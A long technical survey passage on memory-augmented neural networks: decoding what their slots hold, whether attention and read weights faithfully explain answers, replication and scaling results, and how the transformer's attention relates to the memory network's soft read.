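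The plotted example covers seven stations and the 18 links between them. While reading the map, the network wrote each link to its own slot. It then stored the question in the same memory. The question gave Victoria as the starting point and seven instructions to follow: north twice on the Victoria line, east on the Central, south on the Northern, west on the Piccadilly, north on the Bakerloo and east on the Central again.

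To answer, the network used two read heads. One followed the record of write order forwards to fetch the instructions one at a time. The other searched by content for the next link. Its last search key, when decoded, gave a starting station and a line but no destination. The slot it found held the complete link, which supplied the answer, Tottenham Court Road. The network had learned to search with part of a fact and get back the rest, an ability that Miller and colleagues had built into key-value memory networks by hand.

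The DeepMind team had a less precise idea of how the network found shortest paths. Their visualisation suggested that it explored outwards from both the start and the destination until it found a connection. It solved little more than half of the four-step problems on the Underground map, and this general description of its strategy doesn't explain why it failed on the others.

In its other decoding experiment, the team tried to predict the network's future moves from its memory, rather than recover facts it had received. The network worked on a puzzle with numbered blocks on a board. It first read several goals, each labeled with a letter and made up of conditions such as "block 6 below 2". It then received one of the letters and had to move the blocks to meet that goal. The team trained a decoder on the contents of memory just after the network had written that goal down, many steps before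 it had to act. Over 800 random episodes, the decoder predicted the first move with 89% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing from how often the network made each move.

The team concluded that the network had made a plan and written it to memory. The gap between 89% and 17% is large and comes from many episodes, which makes this the best-supported finding about the memory's contents. It is less certain that the slots held a decision. The best first move depends on the goal and the arrangement of the blocks, and the network had information about both. If the slots recorded this information in a convenient form, a decoder might work out the likely move before the network had chosen one. The use of logistic regression makes this less likely, because such a simple classifier can do little computation of its own, but doesn't rule it out.

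In the same puzzle, the team averaged the contents of the slots for each goal and plotted the averages on a two-dimensional map that places similar vectors close together. Each goal label had its own pattern in the memory. This shows that the network stored goals consistently, but not what the patterns mean.

### Slots named after people and things

Henaff, Weston and colleagues at Facebook tried to make slots readable through the design of the network. Their 2016 paper, *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, describes a network with a small fixed set of slots, each with a key and a content vector. When a sentence arrives, each slot's gate controls how much its content changes. The gate opens when the sentence matches either the slot's key or its current content. If "Mary" and "ball" have slots, "Mary picked up the ball" should change both. "Mary went to the garden" should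 then change the ball's slot as well as Mary's, because the ball's slot now contains information about Mary. The memory is therefore a running account of the state of the world, whereas a memory network stores the sentences and works out the state when someone asks.

The network can learn its own keys, but for one experiment Henaff and colleagues fixed each key to the vector for a word, such as "milk" or "Mary", to make the network easier to interpret. After it had read a 12-sentence story, they passed the content of each slot through the matrices the network uses to produce answers and looked for the nearest word. The table shows the results, where 1 is the highest possible similarity.

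| Slot | Nearest word | Similarity | True location at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | hallway | 0.135 | hallway |
| Milk | garden | 0.111 | garden |
| John | kitchen | 0.501 | kitchen |
| Mary | garden | 0.442 | garden |
| Sandra | hallway | 0.394 | hallway |
| Daniel | hallway | 0.689 | hallway |
| Bedroom | hallway | 0.367 | (a place) |
| Kitchen | kitchen | 0.483 | (a place) |
| Garden | garden | 0.281 | (a place) |
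| Hallway | hallway | 0.475 | (a place) |

All six people and objects have the right location, although the question at the end of the story was only about the milk. But Henaff and colleagues say that the slots for the four places hold nothing useful or correct, probably because the task never asks a question such as "Who is in the kitchen?" The decoded words don't show that these slots are meaningless. The bedroom's slot gives "hallway" with a similarity of 0.367, three times as high as the correct answer in the milk's slot, so someone who didn't know which questions the network had trained on would trust the wrong entry more.

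This method has an advantage over the DeepMind team's decoder because it reads a slot through the network's own output matrices and needs no extra training. But it leaves out the question, which the network adds to what it reads from memory before producing an answer.

Readable keys may also have reduced accuracy. With a simple encoding that ignores word order, the average error on the bAbI tasks was 13.7% with keys fixed to words and 10.9% with learned keys. Most of the difference comes from the induction task, where the error was 46.5% with fixed keys and zero with learned ones. Other memory networks have also solved this task in one version and failed it in another, so a bad training run may be partly responsible. Henaff and colleagues used learned keys for their main result, an average error of 0.5%. Theirs was the first network to pass all 20 tasks with 10,000 training questions each.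 The slots in the table come from a different network, which was built for inspection.

### Why access was clearer than contents

In these cases, researchers could usually see easily where a network read and wrote, but found it much harder to tell what the slots held. By design, a read weight is always a number between 0 and 1 for a particular slot, so anyone can plot it without knowing anything about the task. The numbers inside a slot have no preset meaning, because training determines what they represent.

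The end-to-end network seems to be an exception only because each slot starts out as a sentence. As with the 2014 design, that sentence shows what went into the memory, but not necessarily what the network took from it.

Researchers needed extra knowledge to read slots that held only vectors. The DeepMind team trained the decoder for the Underground map on slots whose contents they already knew, and it could output only stations and lines. If a slot had also recorded that the network had already used that link, the decoder would not have reported it. The block puzzle shows that this is a practical worry. An inspector could have correctly decoded every slot there as an instruction and still missed that the slots also predicted the network's first move. The DeepMind team found this because they trained a decoder to look for moves.

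Henaff and colleagues didn't need a decoder of this kind, but they had to choose the names of the slots beforehand. That is easy in a story with two objects, four people and four rooms. It would be harder for an archive of news articles, though they suggest software that picks out names in text could supply the list.

### Single examples, small memories and familiar algorithms

Most of these findings come from examples that the researchers chose to print. The exceptions are the 800 puzzle episodes and the average weights on ordinary text. Sukhbaatar and colleagues and Henaff and colleagues also kept only the best of ten runs on each task for their main results, and some of the discarded networks might have had much messier weights.

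The memories were tiny by today's standards. The neural Turing machine had 128 slots, the Underground example fits on a single page, and Henaff and colleagues' table has ten rows. At one millimetre per slot, a plot of 128 slots is about 13 centimetres high, and a plot of a million slots would be a kilometre high. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* acknowledges that small artificial tasks are "easy to generate and interpret", and that real data would need thousands or millions of slots, while the DeepMind team's largest memory had 512.

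The researchers also knew how to solve every task themselves. Anyone who has written a program to copy a list can recognise that procedure in a diagonal line of bright spots, and can tell when a head has gone to the wrong slot. It is less clear what a person should look for when no one knows the right procedure, as with judging whether an essay is persuasive. Still, the inspections did more than confirm expectations. Graves and colleagues had wondered whether the network would sort by priority using a heap, but it used a different method. In associative recall, it invented a code for each item without being told to.

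All of this evidence comes from observing networks as they ran, without changing a slot or a read weight to see whether the answer changed.

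## Whether read weights explain the answer

A slot can have a read weight of 0.9 and still make no difference to the answer. Suppose an end-to-end memory network holds facts about films, and someone asks which language *Blade Runner* is in. The network puts 0.9 of its read weight on the slot that says the film is in English, and answers "English". Someone then deletes that slot and repeats the question, and the network still answers "English".

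A slot can have a high read weight but little effect on the answer, because the answer also depends directly on the question. In the network's last step, Sukhbaatar and colleagues add the question's vector to what the memory returned, so each possible answer gets part of its score from the memory and part from the question. If most films in the training data were in English, the question alone might give "English" a score of 4 and "French" a score of 0, with the slot adding another 2 to "English". If those are the only two possible answers, the probability of "English" is 99.8% with the slot and 98.2% without it. The read weight accurately records what the network fetched, but the fetched slot barely changed the answer's probability.

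The contents of the other slots can have the same effect. Many networks pass a text through a recurrent encoder before they weight its parts, so the vector for each word carries some information about the words around it. In "what a waste of time", the vector for "time" may hold most of what matters about "waste", so deleting the vector for "waste" changes little. If a second slot repeats the fact, deleting the first may also change little, even though the network may well have relied on it.

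In 2019, three groups tested how far people could trust attention weights. Attention computes weights in the same way as soft reading but usually spreads them over the words or sentences of a single text.

### Other weights, same answer

If attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of which words mattered, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested both expectations on tasks including classifying film reviews, recognising diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions.

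For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each word. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. A tau of 0.17 means the rankings agree on the order of a little over 58% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. They ran the test on networks with a recurrent encoder and on simpler ones that encode each word separately.

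| Task | Recurrent encoder | Each word encoded separately |
|---|---|---|
| bAbI, one supporting sentence | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two supporting sentences | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three supporting sentences | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Questions about CNN news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Removing words one at a time and measuring the change in the output also gave low correlations with the attention weights for the recurrent networks. Jain and Wallace suspected the recurrent encoder was the cause, because each attention weight applies to a vector that any word in the text may have influenced, while a reader sees the weight printed over a single word.

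On bAbI, the recurrent networks answered all the one-sentence questions correctly but only 48% of the two-sentence ones, and the simpler networks did markedly worse at question answering. The 0.84 therefore probably comes from a network that got most of its answers wrong. Its weights still matched what drove its output, which is all the test measures.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for the most different set of weights that would keep the output within 0.01 of the original, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the network had put much of its weight on "waste". The search found weights that favoured "was" instead, and the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. Shuffling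 the weights of that review changed the output by a median of 0.006. Results like this were common, but when the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights usually did change the output, probably because a few words in the notes were enough to determine the answer.

Different weights can give the same answer because the output of a two-way classification depends on one number, the weighted sum of the words' scores. If four words have scores of 2, 2, 0 and 4, putting half the weight on each of the first two gives 2, and so does putting half on each of the last two, though the two sets of weights have no word in common. Reviews in the film collection average 179 words, so many different sets of weights can give the same sum.

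### Removing the heaviest item

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked the narrower question of whether the item with the largest weight mattered to the layer immediately after it. They trained networks to sort questions by topic and to predict review ratings. Then they set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the network's decision changed. Zeroing and rescaling affects the other weights in the same way as deleting a memory slot.

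The main networks weighted whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Across the four datasets, removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of cases. It still mattered more than a randomly chosen sentence. In 8% to 12% of cases, removing the highest-weighted sentence changed the decision but removing the random one did not. The reverse happened in 1% to 3%. Serrano and Smith attribute the low rate of changed decisions partly to repetition, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough.

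They then removed items in order of attention weight until the decision changed, and compared this with removing them in order of gradient, which measures how strongly the decision would respond to a small change in each weight. In every network with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Networks that weighted single words after a recurrent encoder often kept their decision until most of the words were gone, even though the texts were hundreds of words long.

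The encoder made a large difference here too. Decisions changed much sooner in networks whose encoder let each word influence only its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still in networks with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention was about as good a guide as the gradient, or better. Removing the encoder lowered the accuracy of the sentence-level networks by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points, a modest loss in exchange for weights that are easier to trust.

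### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that attention agreed poorly with other measures of importance, but objected to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights directly and separately for each text, so they never showed that any one network would produce them all.

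Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether attention improved classification by training networks whose weights were always equal. On two collections of news texts, the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, fell only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Shuffling the weights could have made little difference on such tasks, and they dropped both from the rest of the study, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The loss was larger elsewhere, for example from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. When they trained the same network from eight random starting points, the weights for patients without diabetes varied considerably between runs, which makes the variety that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

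Their third test gave the weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with weights from the trained recurrent network, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.863 with equal weights. On the diabetes notes, the three scores were 0.753, 0.699 and 0.404. The recurrent network's weights had evidently picked out informative words.

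Finally, they trained a second complete network to copy the first one's outputs while moving its weights as far from the first one's as possible. This fairer version of the original search partly succeeded. On film reviews the second network scored 0.906, as good as the first, and its weights were an average distance of 0.405 from the first one's, where 0.69 is the maximum. But weights from such adversarial networks worked poorly in the simple network on three of the four tasks. On film reviews the simple network scored 0.700 with them, well below its score with equal weights.

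The attention in these networks does carry information about which words matter for the task. The reply is weaker on whether a particular answer depended on a particular word, because what helps the simple network need not be what the first network used. Wiegreffe and Pinter make a similar point when they distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which describe how the network reached its output. A person checking a system before correcting it needs a faithful explanation, but Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution to anyone who wants a single faithful account from attention.

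### What carries over to memory networks

The problem with recurrent encoders mostly doesn't affect the memory networks built at Facebook in 2014 and 2015. Sukhbaatar and colleagues make each slot's vector by adding the vectors of the words in one sentence and a vector for the sentence's place in the story, so the slot contains nothing from other sentences. Their design is closest to the networks with separately encoded words, where the weights did best. The neural Turing machine and the differentiable neural computer are closer to the recurrent case when they have recurrent controllers, because what the controller writes can depend on everything it has read so far. Recurrent entity networks are designed to mix facts, for example by adding Mary's new location to the slot for the ball.

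The ease of finding alternative weights probably carries over only partly to memory networks. A network that must choose among many words has less freedom to produce the same output from different weights than one that outputs a single number, and Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that answers to questions about news articles were considerably harder to change by shuffling the weights.

Memory networks also have two problems of their own. First, an end-to-end memory network adds the question to the weighted sum before computing its output, whereas the classifiers of 2019 used only the weighted sum. Second, memory networks read in several hops, so a fact deleted from one hop can still affect the answer through another. In the milk story, the network focused on "John took the milk there" in both of its first two hops. If the sentence were deleted from the second hop alone, the query would still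 contain what the first hop had fetched.

These experiments used fairly small classifiers, and Serrano and Smith warned that the kinds of attention in transformers, the design behind today's language models, might behave differently. There is reason to expect more mixing in transformers, because each attention layer after the first works on vectors that earlier layers have already blended.

### Answering without the story or the question

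Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested key-value memory networks more directly. They trained one set of networks normally, a second with randomised stories, so that the memory held nothing useful, and a third with randomised questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on six of the 20 bAbI tasks.

| Task | Normal data | Story randomised | Question randomised |
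|---|---|---|---|
| One supporting sentence | 100 | 18 | 53 |
| Two supporting sentences | 100 | 17 | 86 |
| Three supporting sentences | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| Pronouns for two people | 94 | 18 | 94 |
| Relative size | 93 | 91 | 53 |
| People's motives | 100 | 70 | 100 |

On the tasks that ask where something is, the network without a usable story did about as well as random guessing among six places, so the memory was essential for those tasks. The question mattered less, since a network that never saw the right question still answered 86% of the two-sentence problems correctly. The stories must contain patterns that reveal the answer, and a network that uses them could put its weights on the right sentences without connecting them to the question.

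The size task is the most worrying for anyone who interprets hop weights. Sukhbaatar and colleagues published an example in which the second and third hops picked out exactly the two comparisons needed. Yet the question alone is enough to answer 91% of these problems, probably because the program that wrote the stories gave each object the same size every time. Hop weights that pick out the right comparisons on this task are therefore weak evidence that the network worked out the answer from the story.

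Kaushik and Lipton found a similar result on human-written text. The Children's Book Test gives a network 20 sentences from a book and asks for a word missing from the next one. Key-value networks chose the right verb 52.5% of the time with the passage and 55.7% without it, and the right preposition 55.2% of the time with it and 56.9% without.

These results show what a network can do when it is trained without the story. Kaushik and Lipton trained a separate network for each condition, so the results don't show that a normally trained network doesn't use its memory. Testing that would require emptying a network's memory after normal training.

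### Controllers that bypass the memory

The differentiable neural computer's controller also feeds the output directly, so it can learn to answer without the memory. To measure how often this happened, Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, trained identical networks from different random starting points on bAbI tasks. They then compared how well each network performed using only the memory's part of the output and using both parts. Networks that relied heavily on the memory did well, while in those that failed to learn the task properly, the memory had almost no influence on the answer.

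Franke and colleagues think the cause lies early in training, when the direct path from the controller to the output gives a quick reward and the memory returns noise that the controller learns to ignore. They switched off a random 10% of the controller's direct output at each training step, a method they call bypass dropout. In a version of the machine without the links that record write order, it lowered the average error across all 20 tasks from 17.6% to 9.7%. The direct path is fully open after training, so the method makes reliance on the memory more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

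*Partially Non-Recurrent Controllers for Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (Taguchi and Tsuruoka, 2018) reports the same weakness in neural Turing machines trained on the copying task. With an ordinary LSTM controller, only three of ten machines learned to copy perfectly. The other seven got part of the output right without reading from the slots where they had written the sequence, because the controller reproduced that part from its own state. Plots of the reads and writes revealed this, whereas the output alone might have suggested that the machines were using the memory.

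Taguchi and Tsuruoka then changed the controller so that its recurrent state could steer the heads but not feed the output directly. All ten machines now copied perfectly. But when a machine with a simpler recurrent controller had to reverse a sequence, it often produced partly correct output without reading the stored items in reverse. It seems to have kept some of the sequence in its state and passed it to the output through the memory, writing to several slots at each step and reading from one. The answer did depend on the slot being read, but the machine had filled that slot moments earlier with information held elsewhere.

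*Learning to Remember More with Less Memorization* (2019) argues that the controller can skip most writes and run faster because its hidden state also retains recent input. This is sensible, but it leaves more of the model's information outside the external memory, where it doesn't appear in a log of reads and writes.

### Using a trace as a hypothesis

The slot with the highest read weight is therefore a good first guess about which slot mattered. To check the guess, a researcher can write down how the answer should change if the slot's content changes, then change it. In the milk story, the network's last hop put all its weight on "John moved to the hallway", and the network answered "hallway". If the network relied on that sentence, changing it to "John moved to the garden" should change the answer to "garden".

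Replacing the sentence is a more informative test than deleting it. After deletion, the story no longer supports any answer, so the test can show at most that the answer changed. Deletion also gives the network an input unlike those it trained on, although this matters less for end-to-end memory networks, because Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained some of them with randomly inserted empty slots.

The change has to reach every copy of the fact, so the slot must be altered for all the hops at once, along with any duplicates, such as the reversed triples in a film memory. As a comparison, changing "Mary went back to the bedroom", which had a weight of zero throughout, should leave the answer at "hallway". If it doesn't, that sentence affected the answer in a way the read weights didn't show. Emptying the whole memory shows how well the network can answer from the question and its trained weights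 alone. This takes more than one story to measure, since a network guessing among six places will say "hallway" about a sixth of the time.

Recording the probability of each answer is better than recording only the most probable one. In the *Blade Runner* example, the answer stayed the same but its probability fell slightly, as one would expect of a slot that contributed a little.

If the answer doesn't change as predicted, the fact may be in another slot, the question, the controller's state or the trained weights, and each can be checked. In a language model, the trained weights are a likely place, since the model Verga and colleagues built mostly failed to give the new answer after they edited its fact memory.

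The contents of a slot are harder to replace when they are vectors, because nobody knows how to write "garden" as a vector the machine would understand. One solution is to run the machine on a second story in which John goes to the garden, then copy the vector it writes into the same slot in the first run. The test should cover many stories and several separately trained copies of the network, since Franke and colleagues found that random initialization alone could determine whether a machine used its memory.

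## What replications and scaling attempts found

If the random starting point can decide whether a network uses its memory, a published score depends partly on how many networks the researchers trained and which one they reported. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained ten and kept the one with the lowest training error, so the choice didn't depend on the test answers, and anyone who trains ten networks could do the same. But the best of ten runs is a poor guide to how a single run will do. Even if each run has only a 30% chance of success, at least one of the ten will succeed 97% of the time.

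### Best runs and typical runs

Rae and colleagues trained each of their networks on bAbI 15 times and reported both the best run and the average. The networks learned all 20 tasks together, with 10,000 questions per task.

| Network | Error, best run | Tasks failed, best run | Error, average of 15 runs | Tasks failed, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 28.0% | 17 | 28.7% | 17.1 |
| Neural Turing machine | 17.5% | 13 | 26.6% | 15.5 |
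| Differentiable neural computer | 5.2% | 4 | 12.8% | 8.2 |
| Sparse differentiable neural computer | 2.9% | 1 | 6.4% | 4.1 |

The LSTM performed consistently poorly, while the results of the networks with external memory varied widely. A typical neural Turing machine barely beat the LSTM on these questions, which Rae and colleagues attributed to its having no way to allocate memory slots.

The 3.8% error that the DeepMind team published for the differentiable neural computer also came from its best run, which failed two tasks. The average error was 16.7%, with about 11 tasks failed. Csordás and Schmidhuber rebuilt the model and got an average error of 16.9%, so the typical result does replicate.

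One explanation for failed runs comes from the induction task, which asks for one animal's colour given that of another of the same species. Franke and colleagues examined the training stories and found that the right colour often appears several times. A network that picks the most frequent colour word, and guesses otherwise, is right more than half the time. Training can settle on this shortcut and stop improving. Networks that fail the task usually get 52% to 54% of the answers wrong, which is somewhat worse than the shortcut would do.

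Franke and colleagues trained their network first on altered stories in which all the colours and animals differed, so that counting was useless, and then on the original stories. This reduced the error on the task from 52.6% to zero. In 2015, Sukhbaatar and colleagues had reduced it from 53.6% to 1.6% by leaving softmax out of the memory at the start of training and putting it back once progress stopped. In both cases the finished network had the same design as the one that failed.

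### Rebuilding the neural Turing machine

Graves and colleagues didn't release their code, so other researchers had to work from the 2014 paper. Collier and Beel found seven open-source versions. The developers of three reported that gradients sometimes became "not a number", an undefined value such as zero divided by zero, which ruins the training run. Others reported slow learning or didn't say how fast their versions learned.

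The Neural Turing Machines paper didn't specify the initial contents of the memory, where the heads point before the first step, what the controller receives as its first "read" vector, or which functions keep the controller's outputs within their allowed ranges. Collier and Beel suspected that the initial contents mattered most and compared the three schemes they had found in existing code: filling every slot with 0.000001, drawing random numbers, and letting training choose the starting values. They trained ten networks with each scheme and compared the median errors.

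| Task | Learned start, time relative to constant | Random start, time relative to constant |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 3.5 times as long | not solved in the time allowed |
| Repeated copying | 1.43 times | 1.35 times |
| Associative recall | 1.15 times | 5.3 times |

Initializing the memory with constant values worked best in every comparison, yet five of the seven open-source versions used random values. Collier and Beel suggested that random values might put the memory into states at test time that did not occur in training. They may also cause accidental matches in a content search.

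The starting contents don't explain the crashes, because the three versions with reported crashes used different starts: one constant, one learned and one random. A likelier cause is division by very small numbers, which can happen during sharpening.

With its memory initialized to constant values, the reimplemented Neural Turing Machine trained stably and learned copying, repeated copying and associative recall about as fast as the original. An LSTM took four to five times as long to learn copying and didn't solve associative recall in the time allowed. The 2014 paper's central claims therefore held up on three of its five tasks. Collier and Beel didn't test the other two, sorting and bit prediction. Their results are medians of ten runs, which can look good even when four runs have failed.

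In *Learning Numeracy*, Castellini (2019) trained neural Turing machines to add and multiply binary numbers of up to eight bits, then tested them on numbers of up to 48 bits. On addition, the machine with a feedforward controller generalized to longer numbers far better than a standard LSTM, but the machine with an LSTM controller did slightly worse than the standard LSTM. On multiplication, the standard LSTM reached a lower training error than either machine.

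Castellini also plotted the reads and writes during addition. The feedforward machine stored the first number in consecutive slots, then read back the matching bit as each bit of the second number arrived. The other machine gradually stopped writing to memory, probably because it had begun to rely on its hidden state, and the plot did not show how it added.

### Searches that the stored data distort

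Csordás and Schmidhuber criticized comparing a key with a whole slot because this can lower the right slot's score. It can also make the wrong slot win. Suppose each slot has three numbers, where the first two are a tag and the third is data. Slot A holds (1, 1, 3) and slot B holds (1, 0, 0.5). The controller needs the data stored under the tag (1, 1). The data isn't known yet, so the controller searches with (1, 1, 0). Under cosine similarity, slot B scores higher than slot A, even though slot A has the right tag.

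1. Multiplying the key with each slot gives 2 for A and 1 for B, so A is ahead.
2. Cosine similarity then divides by the length of the key and of the whole slot, data included. A's large data value makes it the longer vector, and the scores become 0.43 for A and 0.63 for B.
3. With a key strength of 10, softmax gives B a weight of 0.89 and A only 0.11.

The data being searched for causes the machine to read mostly from the wrong slot. Write heads use the same search, so an attempt to erase A would remove 89% of B and 11% of A. Someone who knows A's slot number can delete it directly, but someone who has to search by its tag may delete the wrong slot.

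Csordás and Schmidhuber let the controller produce a mask, which hides the unknown part of both key and slot before the comparison. In the example, A now scores 1 and B scores 0.71, and A gets 95% of the weight. The mask can change with each search, so it is more flexible than a fixed division into keys and values. When they had a network retrieve the second half of stored items and then the first half, its mask changed accordingly.

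### Freed slots that a search can still find

Freed slots keep their contents, so the machine can also confuse old data with new, for example when it stores and repeats one sequence after another and tags the slot where each begins.

1. It writes the first sequence, reads it back and frees each slot.
2. It writes the second sequence into other slots and tags the starting slot in the same way.
3. It searches for the tag. The old and new starting slots match equally well, so each gets half the weight, and the machine reads a blend of the two.

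With three old tags still in memory, the right slot would get only a quarter of the weight. The original machine failed on this task when Csordás and Schmidhuber gave it as many as 14 sequences.

Csordás and Schmidhuber's remedy shrinks a slot's contents by the same factor as its usage value. Cosine similarity ignores length, so this works only because programmers add a tiny constant to the lengths to avoid dividing by zero. Once a slot is nearly empty, that constant outweighs what is left and pulls the score towards zero. The wipe has to be almost total. If the constant is a millionth, a slot of length 1 that has shrunk by 99% still scores 0.9999 against its old key. They found that the gates that free slots are usually almost fully open, so the wipe was thorough enough in practice. Together with sharper links between successive writes, the wipe let the machine solve the task perfectly.

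Anyone deleting information by hand should therefore overwrite every number in the slot. Masking and wiping together cut the average bAbI error from 16.9% to 9.5%, so these faults had also been reducing the machine's accuracy on ordinary questions.

### How the machine used its memory to answer questions

Franke and colleagues examined the differentiable neural computer's gates as it answered bAbI questions. It retrieved its answers by content search alone, and the links recording write order had little effect. The researchers found no clear logic in when it wrote, freed a slot or chose a new one.

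In the original bAbI set-up, the links took up half the computer memory used in training. Removing them raised the average error by only about one percentage point. Combining bypass dropout with a rescaling of the controller's signals then reduced the error to 6.3%, and adding a second controller that read the text backwards reduced it to 3.2%. With the second controller, the question can influence what the model stores from the story, so its memory may hold only what is needed to answer that question.

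After the changes in training, the gates also became easier to interpret. The machine skipped words such as articles and prepositions, put new information in unused slots and searched for existing slots when it had something to add to them. Franke and colleagues plotted the gates for only one story, from the easiest task, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that a log of memory operations is more informative when training has gone well.

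Despite these repairs, Liang, Fang and colleagues still described the machine as held back by high complexity, slow learning and poor robustness in tests in *A Brain-inspired Memory Transformation based Differentiable Neural Computer for Reasoning-based Question Answering* (2023). They tested their own improved version on bAbI.

### From 128 slots to millions

The neural Turing machine had 128 memory slots in 2014. The same year, Weston and colleagues stored 14 million facts in a memory network. Their task was much easier to scale because the network stored each fact once and searched its memory once per question, whereas a neural Turing machine reads and rewrites its whole memory at every step.

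Grouping the facts into buckets by clusters of similar words made the search 80 times faster and lowered F1 only from 0.82 to 0.80. Using one bucket per word made it 1,000 times faster but lowered F1 to 0.68. The network was re-ranking candidate answers that other systems had proposed and people had marked right or wrong, so the scores don't show how often it would have found the right fact among all 14 million on its own.

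Rae and colleagues tackled the harder problem of a large memory that the network also writes to. With a million slots, one training step took 12 seconds for a neural Turing machine and 7 milliseconds for their sparse version. With 64,000 slots and a sequence of 100 steps, training the neural Turing machine needed 29 gigabytes of computer memory, mostly to keep a record of past states. The sparse version needed 7.8 megabytes, plus 53 megabytes to set up the memory.

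The sparse network saved time by reading only the few best-matching memory slots, which it found through an index that groups similar vectors. The index doesn't always find the best matches, but this did little harm in training. The sparse network learned copying about as fast as the full network, and learned associative recall and sorting faster. With the same amount of computer memory, the full networks had room for 64 slots and the sparse ones for two million. After training on recall sequences of up to 10,000 steps, the sparse network did much better than chance on sequences of 200,000, but was far from accurate. The tasks were mostly artificial.

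Sparse reading should make a trace much shorter. In the learning experiments, each of four heads read four slots, so a person would need to check at most 16 slots per step, even in a memory of millions. But anyone who edits a slot by hand would also have to update the index, or searches would still treat the slot as holding its old contents.

Rae and colleagues left the freeing mechanism out of their sparse differentiable neural computer because it had so many slots that there was less need to reuse them. Outdated facts in a very large memory could therefore remain searchable for a long time.

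### Real text

Franke and colleagues tested their improved machine on CNN news articles, where it had to fill in a name missing from a summary. Although nobody had adapted the design to this task, it got a respectable 69.8% right, compared with 77.9% for the best specialised system of the time and 63.0% for an early one.

The basic memory network did far worse on medical text. In *Why can't memory networks read effectively?*, Šuster, Sushil and Daelemans (2019) chose it partly for its "transparent and extensible architecture". They used about 100,000 questions built from reports on individual patients. Each question had a missing medical problem, test or treatment to fill in from the text. The scores below are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

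| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Memory network | 16.8 |
| Classifier that sees only the question | 15.1 |
| Always choosing the term most frequent in the text | 19.0 |
| Memory network answering with the term from its top-weighted slot | 34.7 |
| Memory network passing on only its top-weighted slot | 36.8 |
| Choosing the passage most similar to the question | 43.7 |
| BiDAF, the best other reading system | 52.8 |

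Part of the trouble was the network's output, which had a separate set of weights for each of some 567,000 possible answers. About 60% of the answers in the development data had never been answers in training. Testing only on questions whose answers did appear there raised the score to 25.0. Giving the network just ten candidate answers for each of these questions raised the score to 57.5, which suggests that a short list of possible answers makes a task much easier.

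The other cause was soft reading. The largest read weight averaged only 0.016, so more than 98% of the weight fell on other slots. When Šuster and colleagues had the network read only the highest-weighted slot, much as the 2014 network had done, the score more than doubled.

However, their scoring formula made sharp weights impossible because it applied softmax directly to cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, without a key strength to enlarge the differences. With 100 filled slots, the largest possible weight is about 0.07, and with 300 it is about 0.02. They had tried other ways of scoring, including one with trained weights, but kept this one because it was simple and worked well. The flat weights may still reflect this version more than memory networks in general.

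On the Children's Book Test, the same network matched earlier results, but its scores barely depended on the passage. It scored 44.5% with the passage and 43.1% without it for named people and places, and 67.5% with it and 67.2% without it for verbs. This agrees with Kaushik and Lipton's finding that the test often doesn't require the passage.

Memory networks can sometimes choose the right answer even when it was not an answer in training. In *Hierarchical Memory Networks for Answer Selection on Unknown Words*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2016) tested end-to-end memory networks on artificial conversations about booking flights and hotels, where most answers were names or numbers that had not been answers in training. On Chinese flight bookings, a network with three hops got about 1% of the questions wrong, compared with 79% for a network with one hop. But these conversations had at most 16 sentences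 and followed set patterns, while the medical reports contained an average of 112 possible answers each.

Šuster and colleagues tested only a basic memory network on two datasets, and expected that better word vectors might help. Most of the systems that beat it on the medical questions used recurrent encoders. These encoders help with real prose, but they had also made attention weights a poor indicator of which words mattered.

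## Why transformers took over the work of explicit memory

While some researchers were still fixing problems in the differentiable neural computer, a group working mostly at Google was trying to make translation systems better and faster to train. Their paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), introduced the transformer, which reads text through attention alone and carries no hidden state from one word to the next. Transformers now underlie almost all large language models, while neural Turing machines and memory networks have become rare. The transformer's central operation is nearly the same soft read that end-to-end memory networks used, but the other parts of explicit memory fell out of use.

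### The same reading formula

Vaswani and colleagues describe end-to-end memory networks as models that repeat attention instead of moving along the sequence word by word. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had described their network similarly in 2015, as a recurrent network whose steps are memory lookups. They also credited an earlier translation system that searched the source sentence before choosing each word of its output. Their network extended that idea to several searches per answer.

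The memory network's read, for a single query $u$, is

$$p = \text{softmax}(u \cdot m), \qquad o = \sum_i p_i c_i$$

and the transformer's is

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

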